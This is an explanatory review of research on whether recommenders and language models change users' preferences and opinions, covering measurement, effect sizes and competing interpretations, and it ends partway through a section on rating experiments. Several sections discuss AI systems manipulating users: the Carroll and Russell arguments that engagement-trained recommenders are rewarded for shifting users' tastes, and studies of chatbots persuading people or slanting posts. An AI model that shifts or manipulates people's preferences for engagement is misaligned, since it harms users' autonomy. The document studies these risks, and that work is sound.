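# Do recommenders and language models change what people want and think? The empirical evidence

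## What counts as changing a preference or an opinion

A recommender is software that selects or ranks items such as songs, videos or posts for each user. A language model is an AI system trained on text to produce text, such as the ones behind chatbots and writing assistants. Much of what people now hear, watch and read reaches them through these systems. Economists, psychologists, computer scientists and political scientists have run experiments to find out whether the systems change the people who use them. Their answers differ, partly because they count different things as a change. Different studies measure plays, survey answers or petition signatures, none of which is the same thing as a person's taste.

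### How the systems choose

A music service holds millions of tracks and can show a listener perhaps twenty at a time. Its recommender first narrows the catalogue to a few hundred tracks, often ones that people with similar histories have played. It then predicts how likely the listener is to finish, save or skip each track, combines these predictions into a score, and ranks the tracks by score. The service records what she does next and uses it to make later predictions.

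Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, define a recommender as a rule that takes every list a user has seen, and every choice she made from those lists, and returns the next list. Recommenders are usually designed to raise engagement, such as clicks or listening time. Traditionally they were optimized only for the user's next choice. To raise engagement over the long run, companies have increasingly turned to reinforcement learning, which rewards a program for results over many steps. Carroll and colleagues argue that this training can reward moving users toward tastes that are easier to satisfy, but they concede that nobody had yet measured how far this happens in practice.

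A language model composes an answer piece by piece instead of selecting items from a catalogue, drawing each piece from probabilities it learned from a very large body of text. Developers then adjust the model using human feedback. People rate or compare its answers, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict those ratings, and further training makes highly rated kinds of answer more likely. If a chatbot leans one way on rent control, the lean may therefore come from the original text, the raters, the developer's instructions, or the way the user phrased the question. Experimenters studying recommenders vary which items people see, while those studying language models vary the words and arguments themselves.

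### One listener, four explanations

Suppose a woman has used a music service for years and played almost no jazz. In March the service starts recommending jazz, and by June it makes up a quarter of her plays. What has changed?

A recommender may change what a listener plays without changing her taste. In their simulations, Carroll and colleagues assume that a user's chance of picking an item depends on how common it is in the list and how much she values it. Suppose a listener is three times as likely to pick a pop track as a jazz track when the two appear side by side. If a tenth of the recommended tracks are jazz, about 4% of her plays will be jazz. If half are jazz, that share rises to 25%, even though her taste is the same. The share would also be 25% if the list stayed at one-tenth jazz but her taste flipped, so that she was three times as likely to pick jazz as pop when shown both.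 Someone with only the log of plays can't tell which of these happened, but the service's engineers could, because they know what it showed her.

A listener who switches from pop to jazz may have changed what she says about herself rather than what she likes. Her friends can see her listening profile, she has begun to describe herself as a jazz person, and she plays what fits that description. She would also rate jazz highly in a survey. If the profile were hidden, she might go straight back to pop.

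She may instead have learned about music she would always have loved. She had no idea that small piano trios existed until she got the recommendations. She wants the same things from music as she did in February, and has found more music that offers them.

The last possibility is that three months of listening have changed her taste, and she now chooses to play a record that she knew well in February and disliked. Most people mean this kind of change when they worry that an algorithm is shaping taste, but the fact that a quarter of her plays went to jazz is no better evidence for it than for the other three possibilities.

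*Behaviour* is what a person does, such as playing, clicking, buying or voting. A *preference* is what she would choose or value among options, which may differ from what she clicks or says on one occasion. An *opinion* is a stated view on a factual, moral or political question, usually measured by a survey. "Attitude" means the same thing here.

The definition of preference used here is the ordinary one in philosophy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) treats preferences as subjective comparative evaluations, of the form "this person prefers X to Y", and distinguishes them from matters of fact. In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed a rival definition based on choices alone, with no reference to the mind. Under his definition, the listener's log, together with what was on offer, would be her preference, with no further question of what lies behind it. Economists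 largely did not accept this view in full. A person can have preferences about things she never gets to choose, such as which lottery prize to win, and her choices depend on what she believes about the options as well as on how she values them.

Because of that dependence on belief, knowing and wanting need separate entries. *Persuasion* (DellaVigna and Gentzkow, 2009), a survey of research on messages to consumers, voters, donors and investors, also separates information-based from preference-based models of how persuasion works. The distinction can be hard to apply, as in a case from the philosopher Richard Brandt that an older version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* discusses. A rich man who grew up poor dislikes luxury goods. If he dislikes them because he thinks they will ruin him financially, seeing his bank balance should end the dislike. But the dislike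 may have outlasted the belief, in which case he can know exactly how rich he is and still dislike them. An observer couldn't tell which explanation is right before the man sees his balance.

Real experiments can distinguish some of these cases. The one closest to the jazz listener example took place on MovieLens, a non-commercial site that recommends films but does not show them. *The Economics of Recommender Systems* (Aridor, Kluver and colleagues, 2022) followed more than 1,000 users for six months. It took the 750 films that the site rated most highly for each user and split them at random into three sets. Films in the first set could be recommended. Films in the second could not, but surveys asked the user how good she expected them to be, which made her aware of them without recommending them. Users could find films in the third set only on their own, and they watched 1.2% of them.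 Asking about a film added 0.2 percentage points to that rate, and recommending it added 1.8.

So being reminded that a film exists did little, and most of the effect came from something else the recommendation supplied, which Aridor and colleagues think was information. After the site recommended a film that users had been unsure about, they moved their expectations toward the site's prediction. They also opened recommended films' detail pages far more often. *The Informational Role of Online Recommendations* (Aridor, Gonçalves and colleagues, 2026), a later version of the paper, reports that the informational part matters most for less experienced users. This fits the listener who learned that piano trios exist. But the users may not have learned anything about the films. Their expectations may only have shifted toward the number on the screen, an effect called anchoring. The reported results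 also concern expectations about particular films, so they don't show whether anyone came to want a different kind of film.

A treatment's effect on what people say may also not predict its effect on what they do. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, paid British adults to talk for about seven minutes with an AI model that tried to get them to sign a real petition. The conversations raised both signing and stated support for the petition. However, the effects on support and signing were almost uncorrelated across the 15 versions of the treatment in the first study (0.05), and only weakly correlated in the second study, which used eight persuasion strategies (0.18). How much people felt they had learned correlated strongly with the change in support but not with the change in signing.

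With only 15 points, the first correlation is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.5, and the second result, from eight points, is even less conclusive. In a more informative exploratory analysis, support rose mostly among people who had not favoured the cause, while signing rose mostly among people who already did. A conversation can get someone to act on a view she already held, and anyone who counted only signatures would mistake that for a change of mind.

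Survey answers also miss some changes. Someone who answers *yes* both before and after may have gone from barely agreeing to firmly agreeing. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025) therefore sorts people's reactions to an AI answer into flips, reinforcements, weakenings and moves away from the AI's position, because counting only flips would miss most of these.

People may also have no settled preference to measure. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews decades of work on this in psychology and economics. People's rankings can depend on whether a researcher asks them to choose, rate or name a price, and their momentary wants, practical goals, self-image and lasting values often conflict. The listener may want jazz at nine in the evening and silence at eleven, and also want to be someone who practises the piano. Kanwal and Tran conclude that asking about a preference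 already influences it. That seems right for weak or unfamiliar preferences, which are probably the ones a recommender affects most. Preferences are still worth measuring, but this is a reason to measure each one in more than one way.

### Changed compared with what

A *preference shift* is the difference between a person's preferences after using a system and what they would have been without it. If someone uses a recommender from February to June, the shift is the difference between their preferences in June and what those would have been in June without the recommendations, not the change since February.

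People's tastes move anyway. They age, make friends, see a film about a trumpeter and get tired of what they used to play. Call that movement drift, and a before-and-after difference is the sum of two things:

before-and-after difference = preference shift + drift

Suppose subscribers rate how much they would like to hear jazz on a scale from 0 to 100. Those who get the new recommendations go from an average of 40 in February to 48 in June, a rise of 8 points. If similar subscribers without the recommendations went from 40 to 45 over the same months, 5 of the 8 points are drift and the preference shift is 3.

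Drift can also hide an effect. In simulations by Carroll and colleagues, recommenders built to raise engagement pushed users' tastes toward one region, while users who got random items drifted the opposite way. Comparing users' tastes before and after would therefore have understated the push. Carroll and colleagues chose the setting so that the problem would appear, so the result illustrates how drift can hide an effect but doesn't estimate the effect on any real platform.

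No one can observe the same person over the same month both with and without recommendations, so researchers compare groups instead. They randomly assign some people to receive recommendations and others, the *control group*, to go without. Because the assignment is random, the two groups are alike on average in age, taste, curiosity and everything else, including things nobody thought to record. Changes that would have happened anyway are also the same on average in both groups. The control group's average at the end of the month therefore estimates what the other group's average would have been without recommendations, and the difference between the two averages estimates the effect of the recommendations.

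Comparing subscribers who chose to follow the jazz recommendations with those who ignored them would not show whether the recommendations changed anyone's taste, because people who already leaned toward jazz are more likely to follow them. This self-selection can produce a large gap between the two groups even if the recommendations have no effect.

The method measures average effects, so a mean shift of 3 points could mean that everyone moved by 3, or that one person in ten moved by 30 and the rest not at all. It also needs a control group that the treatment does not reach, and treated subscribers may well send their new playlists to friends in the control group. MovieLens had a similar problem because it randomised films within each user. Watching a recommended film leaves a user less time for films in the control set, which could widen the gap between the two sets somewhat.

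Each study also needs to define "without the system." Carroll and colleagues use a recommender that picks at random to represent having no recommender. A platform experiment may instead compare the current ranking with an older one, with posts in chronological order, or with having no account at all. These comparisons measure different effects. If users end up with the same opinions under two rankings, the rankings may have changed those opinions equally or not at all.

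### Reading the numbers

For yes-or-no outcomes, studies report percentage points, the difference between two percentages. On MovieLens, the share of films watched rose from 1.2% to 3.0%, which is 1.8 percentage points, or a relative increase of 150%. The percentage-point figure measures how many more films people watched. The relative figure is large mostly because people rarely watch any given film.

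For ratings, studies often divide the effect by the standard deviation (SD), the usual spread of answers in a group. If jazz ratings have a spread of 30, the 3-point shift is 3 ÷ 30 = 0.1 SD, which moves someone from the middle of the group to roughly the 54th percentile. Using SDs lets readers compare results from a 0 to 100 scale with results from a 7-point one. However, some researchers instead divide by the spread of people's *changes*, which is often smaller, so the same 3 points can come out as 0.2 SD.

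Effects in percentage points and effects in standard deviations can't be converted into each other without further information. In the second study by Hackenburg and colleagues, seven-minute conversations raised signing by 19.7 percentage points, which sounds huge, and support by 0.15 SD, which sounds modest, among the same people.

Detecting small effects requires large groups. If the standard deviation is 30 points and each group has 100 people, chance alone can put the averages 8 points apart, so a true shift of 3 points (0.1 SD) would be hard to detect. An experiment needs nearly 1,600 people per group to have the conventional 80% chance of detecting a shift that small. A finding of "no significant effect" in a small study therefore often rules out only large effects.

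Many people never use what an experimenter assigns to them. The *intention-to-treat effect* is the average effect of being assigned a treatment, whether or not people use it, and is measured by comparing everyone in the two randomised groups. Suppose the 3-point shift is an intention-to-treat effect and only 60% of the assigned subscribers ever opened the jazz recommendations. If assignment alone does nothing, the effect on the other 40% was zero, and the average effect on the 60% was 3 ÷ 0.6 = 5 points.

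The 5-point estimate assumes that the offer affected only people who used the feature. If the email announcing it also made the non-users a little curious and moved them by 1 point each, the users moved by only about 4.3 points. If 10% of the control group found the recommendations on their own, the estimate rises to 3 ÷ (0.6 − 0.1) = 6 points. Neither 5 nor 6 is an estimate of what would happen if everybody listened, because people who take up an offer usually differ from everyone else. The intention-to-treat figure of 3 points is the better guide to the effect of offering the feature, while the larger figure is the better guide to its effect on people who want it.

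What the control group does also matters. If it does nothing, the difference between the groups includes the effects of being in a study, chatting to a machine and getting seven minutes' attention. An *active control group* does something similar that leaves out the element being tested. In the petition experiments, the control participants also talked to an AI, but about a neutral, non-political subject, so the 19.7-point difference cannot come from the novelty of the chat. It could still include some politeness toward an experimenter whose wishes were fairly easy to guess, although signing meant giving a real name and email address on a separate website, which makes politeness a less likely motive.

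Most surveys take place minutes after the treatment. A *follow-up survey* asks the same people the same questions days or months later, and retention is the share of the immediate effect that remains. Because some people drop out before the follow-up, randomisation no longer guarantees that the treated and control groups are alike. If the subscribers whom the jazz annoyed stop answering, the treated group will look fonder of jazz in September than it would have if everyone had answered.

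## Three readings of the evidence

Researchers can accept every number in a study and still disagree about whether the system changed anyone. Suppose a seven-minute talk with a chatbot raises support for rent control by 0.1 standard deviations (SD) on a survey taken immediately afterwards. One researcher worries because people will have so many such conversations this year. Another notes that the experimenters paid the participants to listen, and that most of them will hear the landlords' side within the month and forget much of both. A third isn't sure that the survey answers reflect a change of mind at all.

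The first researcher holds the *cumulative influence view*, that the systems change their users and that small changes build up over time and across people. The second holds the *minimal effects view*, that the systems mostly reflect preferences people already have and change them little in ordinary life. The third holds the *measurement-limits view*, that present studies record changed answers and changed behaviour but can't show changed preferences. Someone could reasonably hold the minimal effects view about presidential elections and the cumulative influence view about music, because the arguments for each are much stronger in some domains than in others.

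### Small pushes, every day

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, gave the best-known version of the first view in *Human Compatible* (2019). Companies typically design the algorithms that select social media content to maximise click-through, the probability that a user clicks on what she sees. Russell argues that changing her preferences until they are easier to predict achieves this better than simply showing her things she likes, because a predictable user gets items she is likely to click on and so brings in more revenue. He adds that people with more extreme political views tend to be more predictable. Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *The problem of behaviour and preference manipulation in AI systems*, start from Russell's argument and liken the problem to an observer effect, because a program that learns someone's preferences by showing her things may change those preferences.

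The argument doesn't require the program to have a concept of taste. Suppose a music service can give a listener either of two sequences of recommendations. The first suits her present taste, and she plays five tracks a day from it for 100 days, or 500 tracks. The second opens with music she finds a bit dull. She plays four tracks a day for the first 20 days, then gets used to it and plays six a day for the remaining 80, or 560 in all. A program trained only on the next day's plays will pick the first sequence. A program trained on the 100-day total will pick the second, because listeners in its records who got that kind of sequence played more in total.

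This is the incentive that Carroll and colleagues, Russell among them, see in training on long-run engagement. A program trained only on the next click doesn't have it, though it may still change people by accident. The 560 plays also count the same whether the listener discovered music she would always have loved or came to like music she used to dislike. So the training rewards making users easier to please, and teaching them something is one way to do that.

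A recommender may also have an incentive to change users' tastes without being able to. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing users' preferences?*, calls Russell's claim bold and surprising and asks what evidence supports it. If tastes were very hard to change, no sequence of recommendations would yield the extra 60 plays, and training would never find one. People who hold the cumulative view answer that the shifts need not be large, because people use these systems every day.

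The classic defence of small effects is *A Variance Explanation Paradox* (Abelson, 1985), which calculates how much of the variation in whether a major-league batter gets a hit, in one turn at bat, is due to differences in skill. Batters get a hit about 27% of the time, so the variance of a single attempt (the average squared distance from the mean) is 0.27 × 0.73 = 0.197. Their true averages have a standard deviation of about 0.025, so the variance due to skill is 0.025² = 0.000625. Skill therefore explains 0.000625 ÷ 0.197 of the variation, or about a third of 1%. Abelson asked psychologists at Yale who knew both baseball and the statistics to estimate this figure, and the median of their 61 answers was 25%.

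Skill still matters in baseball because its advantages accumulate as a batter comes up many times a season and teams combine hits to score. Abelson suggested that the persuasive effects of advertising might accumulate too, so a study of one exposure could grossly understate the long-run effect.

Funder and Ozer (2019), in *Evaluating Effect Size in Psychological Research*, turned the point into a rule of thumb that a correlation of .05 is very small for explaining single events but potentially consequential before very long. In an experiment with two equal groups, a correlation of .05 equals a difference of 0.1 SD, the size of the rent control effect above. For comparison, they cite an estimated correlation of .11 for the effect of antihistamines on sneezing and runny noses, and many people consider antihistamines worth buying.

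Both papers attach conditions that people who cite them tend to drop. Funder and Ozer require a reliable estimate. Abelson requires statistical assurance that the effect is above zero and a real process by which it accumulates. Without such a process, he says, the effect does not build up over time. Anvari and colleagues (2022), in *Not all effects are indispensable*, think psychologists have gone from automatically dismissing small effects to automatically accepting them. They examined 48 citations of a 2021 paper defending small effects. Thirty-one used it to justify the importance of some effect, and none of the citing articles considered any argument that the effect might not matter. Anvari and colleagues want anyone who claims that a small effect matters to supply evidence, or at least reasoning that could be proved false.

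Small effects on opinion may not add up the way hits do over a baseball season. If a feed nudges someone toward rent control on Tuesday and she has drifted back by Friday, next Tuesday's nudge starts from the same place, and a year of nudges leaves her about where a week did. She would still be slightly more favourable on most days than without the feed, but the effect would stop growing. The cumulative view holds only if the nudges last or come faster than they fade.

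Effects can also build up across people. In Harvard Gazette's *Lately, my algorithm is trash* (2026), Emily Weinstein, who studies teenagers and technology at Harvard, says that feeds reflect teenagers' interests and identities back at them in distorted form. One 16-year-old told her that her feed was full of posts urging people to marry at 18 and have children by 20. The girl knew this wasn't everybody's reality, but said the posts made it seem as though it was supposed to be. If many of her friends get the same posts, they will also encounter the idea through one another.

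The Oxford Internet Institute's *AI-powered social media can subtly manipulate opinion at scale, new study finds* (2026) makes a similar argument about language-model tools that polish people's posts. A tool that slightly slants each post could shift opinion across a whole network, because people who read the slanted posts write posts of their own. The evidence for this step from single posts to public opinion comes from simulations, so it depends on real people influencing each other roughly as the simulated ones do.

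Clementson (2026) supports this view in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, arguing that research on whether ranked feeds change their readers misses their effect on what people post. Ranking gives some messages more reach than others, and people who post notice what spreads and write more of it, which gradually changes the posts available to everyone. In *From Likes to Trusts*, Ceylan and Wood (2026) describe how this could work for a single user. She learns that attention-grabbing posts bring likes even when they're inaccurate, and after enough repetition she shares them out of habit. Germano, Gómez and Sobbrio's *Ranking for engagement* presents a mathematical model of the loop between what users do and what the ranking makes visible. In the model, giving more weight to likes and reshares amplifies misinformation.

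If Clementson is right, the standard experiment can miss effects that reach everyone on a platform. When researchers randomly give half their participants a ranked feed and the other half a chronological one, both halves read posts by people who learned to write under the ranking. Ranking could have made everybody angrier over ten years, and the experiment would still find no difference between the halves. Clementson uses this point to explain how mixed results on short-term persuasion can coexist with serious risks to the information people share. The same problem makes the claim hard to test, because researchers would have to compare whole platforms or whole periods, which differ in many other ways. Even evidence that ranking changed what people post would not show that it changed what readers want.

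Something similar may happen with chatbots. Schneier on Security's *Could ChatGPT Convince You to Buy Something?* (2026) compares writing for chatbots with search engine optimization, which means writing web pages so that search engines rank them highly. People who want a chatbot to repeat their claims have a reason to write in whatever way the chatbot picks up, and other people then read what they wrote.

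### People are hard to move

The minimal effects view is older than any of these systems. In the 1940s Paul Lazarsfeld and colleagues interviewed American voters repeatedly during a presidential campaign and found that the campaign mostly strengthened leanings people already had. The sociologist Joseph Klapper reviewed the research in *The Effects of Mass Communication* (1960) and argued that mass media ordinarily reinforce existing opinions, because people choose programmes they expect to agree with, interpret them in light of their views, and remember the parts that fit. He thought friends and family also do much to reinforce those opinions. He allowed that media could create opinions on new issues, where people had none already.

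Lance Bennett and Shanto Iyengar, in *A New Era of Minimal Effects?* (2008), argued that technology was making this picture more accurate. When there were only a few television channels, people who didn't care about politics saw the news because it was on. Cable and the internet let them avoid it, and let partisans find outlets that already agreed with them. Political messages would then convert few people, because they would mostly reach those who already agreed.

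Recommenders partly fit this story, since they supply more of what people already choose. Cass Sunstein, a law professor at Harvard, told the Harvard Gazette that he likes recommendation algorithms because he wants to hear about new books on constitutional law and not about hockey or Bach. He worries about manipulation, where an algorithm exploits people's lack of information or their biases, such as a focus on the short term. People can lose money and time this way without any change in their preferences. But Bennett and Iyengar's argument assumes that the audience chooses what it sees. When software fills the feed, people may again see things they didn't pick, much as they did when television had three channels.

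The best evidence for the view comes from American election campaigns. *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Kalla and Broockman, 2017) pooled 40 field experiments on campaigns' mail, phone calls, canvassing and advertising, and added nine new ones. Pooling averages the results, giving more weight to the more precise ones. The figures below come from the 40 existing experiments. They show the effect on the campaign's vote share in percentage points, with the range of values compatible with the data.

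| Contact and measurement | Average effect | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| General election, contact in the last two months | 0.13 | −0.29 to 0.55 |
| General election, earlier contact, measured at once | 2.13 | −0.20 to 4.45 |
| General election, earlier contact, measured later | −0.59 | −2.52 to 1.35 |
| Primary elections | 4.51 | −1.40 to 10.42 |
| Ballot measures | 3.23 | 1.44 to 5.03 |

Kalla and Broockman's best guess for the top row is that contact persuades about one voter in 800, or one in 175 on the most optimistic reading of the data. Experiments that randomised whole precincts and used official vote counts instead of surveys found an average effect of −0.02 points, so the near-zero result isn't caused by how people answer surveys.

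Their nine new studies tested door-to-door canvassing by a national organisation, Working America, in 2015 and 2016. The canvassers asked voters which issue mattered most to them, then explained the candidates' records on that issue. Close to the general election, these visits too had an average effect of zero. Incompetent canvassing probably doesn't explain this, because the same organisation changed how people voted in a 2015 primary. Most of the voters had received no other persuasive visit, so too much canvassing doesn't explain it either.

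The rows on timing are the basis for the claim that people forget or return to their earlier views. In one study, the effect of television advertising on support fell from 5.4 points to −0.2. In another, the effect of a mailing fell from 3.0 points to −0.7. Only two experiments followed up an initial gain in this way, so the pattern is only suggestive. Kalla and Broockman also describe the effects of early contact and of contact in primaries as clear, but the pooled intervals for both include zero. The early average rises to 3.2 points, with an interval of 1.3 to 5.0, if one multi-part study that they consider an exception is excluded. Among the positive results, those for ballot measures are the firmest.

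Their explanation is that a general election gives voters a strong cue, the party label, and weeks of arguments from both sides. By November, voters have learned what they care to know, and one more conversation adds little. A ballot measure has no party label and the candidates in a primary all share one, so a message can have more effect.

These zeros can't be the result of opposing campaigns cancelling each other out, which critics of Klapper's generation argued made campaigns look weaker than they were. The experiments randomly chose which individuals to contact, and an opponent who doesn't know who was contacted can't reply only to those people. But voters in both groups were also exposed to the rest of the campaign, so the experiments measure the effect of one more contact. They don't show what would happen to someone who heard only one side for a year.

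In *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context, message, sender, or receiver*, Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020) tested another explanation for small average effects, that advertisements work well on some people and backfire on others. They ran 59 experiments with 49 advertisements from the 2016 presidential race and 34,000 participants. On average, an advertisement moved opinion of the candidate it was about by roughly 0.05 points on a five-point scale. The effects were about as small among Democrats, Republicans and independents, early and late in the campaign, and in contested and safe states, so the small average was not the result of large effects cancelling out.

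This evidence has two limits. Kalla and Broockman theorize that persuasion works better when people have no party label to go by, and there is no party label for piano trios or an unfamiliar brand of headphones. Choosing music is therefore more like voting on a ballot measure than voting for president. Kalla and Broockman's evidence was also thinner for online and television advertising than for mail and canvassing, although their best guess was that those ads had no effect either.

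Kalla and Broockman's exceptions also limit how far their zero applies. In one, a campaign first surveyed voters individually to find the persuadable ones, and its mail then moved votes by 3.9 points. Their later brief, *What Campaigns Need to Know about the Difficulty of Persuading*, describes how Working America ran early experiments to find responsive groups of voters and then concentrated on them. In one state this gained 5.6 more votes per 100 conversations than targeting by polls and intuition. This method is slow and expensive for a campaign, and the experiments turned up such groups only in some elections. A platform that records how millions of people respond to each item already collects much of the data such targeting needs, which is a good reason not to assume that the zero for canvassers also holds for recommenders.

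Felix Simon, who studies the effects of AI on society at Oxford, makes the minimal effects case for chatbots. In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, Simon (2026) accepts that AI models can change minds in experiments, which he says he would have doubted five years earlier. But he calls persuasiveness the easy part. Researchers pay participants to talk to a chatbot, whereas outside an experiment a persuader first has to get people's attention. The persuader then has to change views they may have held for years, which Simon thinks is harder still.

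Attention seems the weaker of Simon's two obstacles, at least for some persuaders. A campaign with a new chatbot has to bring voters to it, but a company whose chatbot people use every day already has their attention, as does a social network. Both still face the obstacle of settled views, though people bring many questions to a chatbot on which they have no settled view, such as which mortgage to take.

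Some researchers still defend this tradition in work on social media. Garrett (2026), in *The limited effects of social media use on misperceptions*, followed two large panels of Americans, one during the 2020 election and one during the pandemic, and paired their survey answers with records of their online activity. Using Facebook, Twitter, YouTube or Instagram was not associated with a statistically significant decline in people's ability to tell true claims from false ones. Garrett didn't randomise social media use, and the study bears only indirectly on preferences because it concerns beliefs about facts.

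### What a changed answer is worth

People who hold the measurement-limits view object to both sides because each infers changes in preference, or their absence, from survey answers and clicks. Part of their case is that people's rankings can depend on how a researcher asks, a point from Kanwal and Tran's review. It goes back to an experiment by the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic (1971), *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*. They offered people pairs of bets with about the same average payoff, such as one that almost always wins $4 and another that wins $16 about a third of the time. Many people chose the safe bet when they had to pick one, but put a higher price on the risky bet when asked to price each.

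Slovic later argued, in *The Construction of Preference* (1995), that people often build a preference when asked for one, out of whatever the question brings to mind. The political scientist John Zaller had proposed something similar for opinions in 1992. In his account, people hold many considerations, some of which conflict, and a survey answer reflects whichever ones come to mind at the time.

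Suppose a woman knows six reasons to oppose rent control and four to support it. She would normally tell a pollster she is mildly against it. After seven minutes with a chatbot that talks about evicted tenants, the four reasons for it are foremost in her mind, and she says she is mildly in favour. She has learned nothing new and wants nothing she didn't want before. A study would be right to record a changed opinion, but that wouldn't show that her preference between the two policies had changed. A week later, she might say she is mildly against it again.

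But this argument is less reassuring than it seems. Voting also involves answering a question. If people form their votes and purchases on the spot, whatever made certain considerations prominent that morning has influenced a real decision, even if they have no lasting preference. People who hold the cumulative view could accept everything Slovic says and add that a feed supplies those considerations every day. They could then claim that the user depends on the feed for the considerations behind her choices, but not that her tastes had changed.

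The other worry is that participants say what they think the experimenter wants. Psychologists call the hints that reveal a study's purpose *demand characteristics*, a term the psychiatrist Martin Orne brought into the study of experiments. In *On the Social Psychology of the Psychological Experiment* (1962), Orne describes looking for a task so pointless that people would refuse to continue. He gave them stacks of sheets of random digits to add up and told them to tear each finished sheet into at least 32 pieces. They went on for hours, apparently assuming the exercise had some scientific purpose. Participants this cooperative might well move their answers a few points on a slider to help the experimenter.

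More recent tests suggest that surveys have only a modest problem with participants giving the answers they think researchers want. *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments* (Mummolo and Peterson, 2019) repeated five experimental designs with over 12,000 participants and told a random subset what the researchers expected to find. The treatment effects stayed about the same, and even paying people to give the expected answer didn't reliably produce it. *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand* (de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth, 2018) used 11 standard tasks and hinted to participants at the results the researchers hoped for. It estimated that typical effects of this kind are no more than about 0.13 standard deviations on average.

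That is reassuring for a study that reports a shift of 0.5 SD, but less so when the shift is 0.1 or 0.15 SD, as it often is in persuasion research, because politeness could account for most of a shift that small. Participants can also guess the purpose of a persuasive chatbot more easily than that of most survey experiments, because it has just spent several minutes arguing for one side. An active control group that chats about gardening gets no such hint, so comparing the two groups doesn't remove this problem.

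However, politeness mostly biases results in one direction. It can make an ineffective persuasive treatment look effective, but it is an unlikely explanation for Kalla and Broockman's zero effects. Unstable answers are a bigger problem for the minimal effects view. If people partly improvise, their answers vary more, so the same true shift looks smaller when measured in standard deviations and takes a larger sample to detect.

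The measurement-limits view can also be stretched so far that no study could count against it, since people might construct a preference whenever they face a question, price or choice. It is more useful as a reason to run specific checks. Besides measuring each preference in more than one way, researchers can have a separate organisation run the follow-up weeks later, and record choices that participants don't connect with the study. If the same change appeared each time, it would be hard to dismiss as an artefact of the question.

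### Where the views part

The three views disagree on five matters, and the 0.1 SD shift on rent control raises all of them. One is whether the survey answer is a valid measure of what the person thinks or wants. The minimal effects view depends on the answer being at least roughly valid, as much as the cumulative view does, because a survey that can't detect a change of preference can't show that none took place.

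Experiments on chatbots establish cause by randomising participants. But the usual evidence on recommenders is a log of what people watched, so self-selection could explain a change in viewing. If someone's viewing drifts toward angry politics, the minimal effects explanation is that she mostly went there by herself.

Another question is how large the effects are outside the laboratory, where nobody pays people to listen. Simon's doubts are mainly about this. Chatbots may persuade very well in experiments and still change few votes, and a feed that people look at for two hours a day may worry even someone unimpressed by the experiments.

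The cumulative view depends more than the other readings on how long a shift lasts. If a shift fades within a week, only repeated exposure could sustain it, and later exposures would have to work as well as the first. The campaign evidence is discouraging on this point, but it comes from contests in which the other side was also campaigning.

The last question is whether the shifts add up, over months for one person or across people who influence one another. Lasting effects make this more likely but don't guarantee it, since someone may respond to the first ten arguments for rent control and ignore the next hundred. Clementson's version doesn't depend on individual shifts. A ranking could change what is available to read without directly changing any reader, and experiments that randomise individual readers would miss this.

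## Whether ratings and clicks show what people want

Recommenders learn about users from their ratings and from behaviour such as likes, replies and watch time. Researchers use the same records to test whether a recommender has changed people's tastes. If the recommender directly influences ratings, or if replies often come from people who hated the post, researchers could find a change in taste that didn't happen or miss a real one.

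### Rating a film beside a prediction

Many services show a predicted rating next to an item, such as 3.5 stars, based on the user's past ratings. Anchoring would pull the user's own rating toward that number. Cosley, Lam and colleagues (2003) tested this in *Is seeing believing?* by asking MovieLens users to rate films they had already rated. Without a prediction, people gave nearly the same ratings as before. When the experimenters showed a "prediction" one point above or below the old rating, people tended to move toward it. They rated toward predictions whether or not these were accurate, although they could also tell when a system was manipulating its predictions.

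These users had seen the films before the experiment, so the prediction can't have changed how much they enjoyed them. Users who didn't remember a film well may have relied on the prediction instead. To rule that out, experimenters need people to rate something they have just seen.

In *Do recommender systems manipulate consumer preferences?* (2013), Gediminas Adomavicius, Jesse Bockstedt, Shawn Curley and Jingjing Zhang tested whether seeing a system's predicted rating changes the rating people give. In one experiment, 206 people watched the same 23-minute episode of a little-known sitcom and rated it from 1 to 5. Before rating it, most of them saw a system rating of either 1.5 or 4.5, which the experimenters had made up. Among people who saw this number before watching, the average rating was 3.48 for those shown the high number and 2.78 for those shown the low one. People who saw no number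 gave the episode 3.22 on average. The three-star gap in predictions moved ratings by 0.70 of a star, or about 0.23 per star. This effect is 0.71 standard deviations, several times the size typical of persuasion research.

Other participants saw the number only after the episode, just before rating it. Their averages were 3.43 and 2.88, a gap of 0.55, which is not significantly different from 0.70. A number shown after the episode can't have changed how much people enjoyed watching it, so the researchers concluded that the number influences people as they decide on a rating. That seems right for the people who saw it afterwards. But each group had only about 30 people, and the data are compatible with an effect up to 0.8 of a star larger when the number comes first. Some people who saw 1.5 beforehand may well have watched in a worse mood.

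In a second experiment, the group built a working recommender that picked each participant a show she hadn't seen. Some participants saw its real prediction of their rating, some saw that prediction raised or lowered by 1.5 stars, and some saw no prediction. Raised predictions led to ratings 0.40 stars above the real prediction and lowered ones to ratings 0.12 below it, so ratings moved about 0.17 stars for each star the prediction was shifted. People who saw the real prediction gave the same average rating as people who saw none. The real prediction could still have drawn some people's ratings up and others' down, but then the ratings should have bunched together, and they didn't. With about 50 people in each group, though, a modest effect would be easy to miss.

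The group then turned to jokes, because one person can rate dozens of them in a sitting. Each participant rated 50 jokes to train the recommender, then rated others shown with predictions that the experimenters had shifted by anything from −1.5 to +1.5 stars. Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues report in *Understanding the Implications of Recommender Systems on Our Views and Behaviors* that the effect was linear, with an average slope of 0.35. Shifting a prediction up or down by one star moved the rating about a third of a star in the same direction.

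The sitcom experiment also tested whether people respond to the number itself or to the system behind it. Some participants read that the recommender was in early development and that its prediction was tentative. Among them, the gap in ratings between people shown high and low predictions was 0.25, which is not statistically significant, compared with 0.70 without the warning. This suggests that people take the prediction as evidence about the show and discount it when the source looks poor, but the difference between the two gaps could be due to chance in groups this small.

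### Putting a price on a song

One objection to all of these results is that stars have no fixed meaning. A viewer who thought the sitcom was all right might call that a 3, then see a 4.5 on the screen and decide that people must give a 4 to shows that are all right. She would then rate it higher without liking it any more than before.

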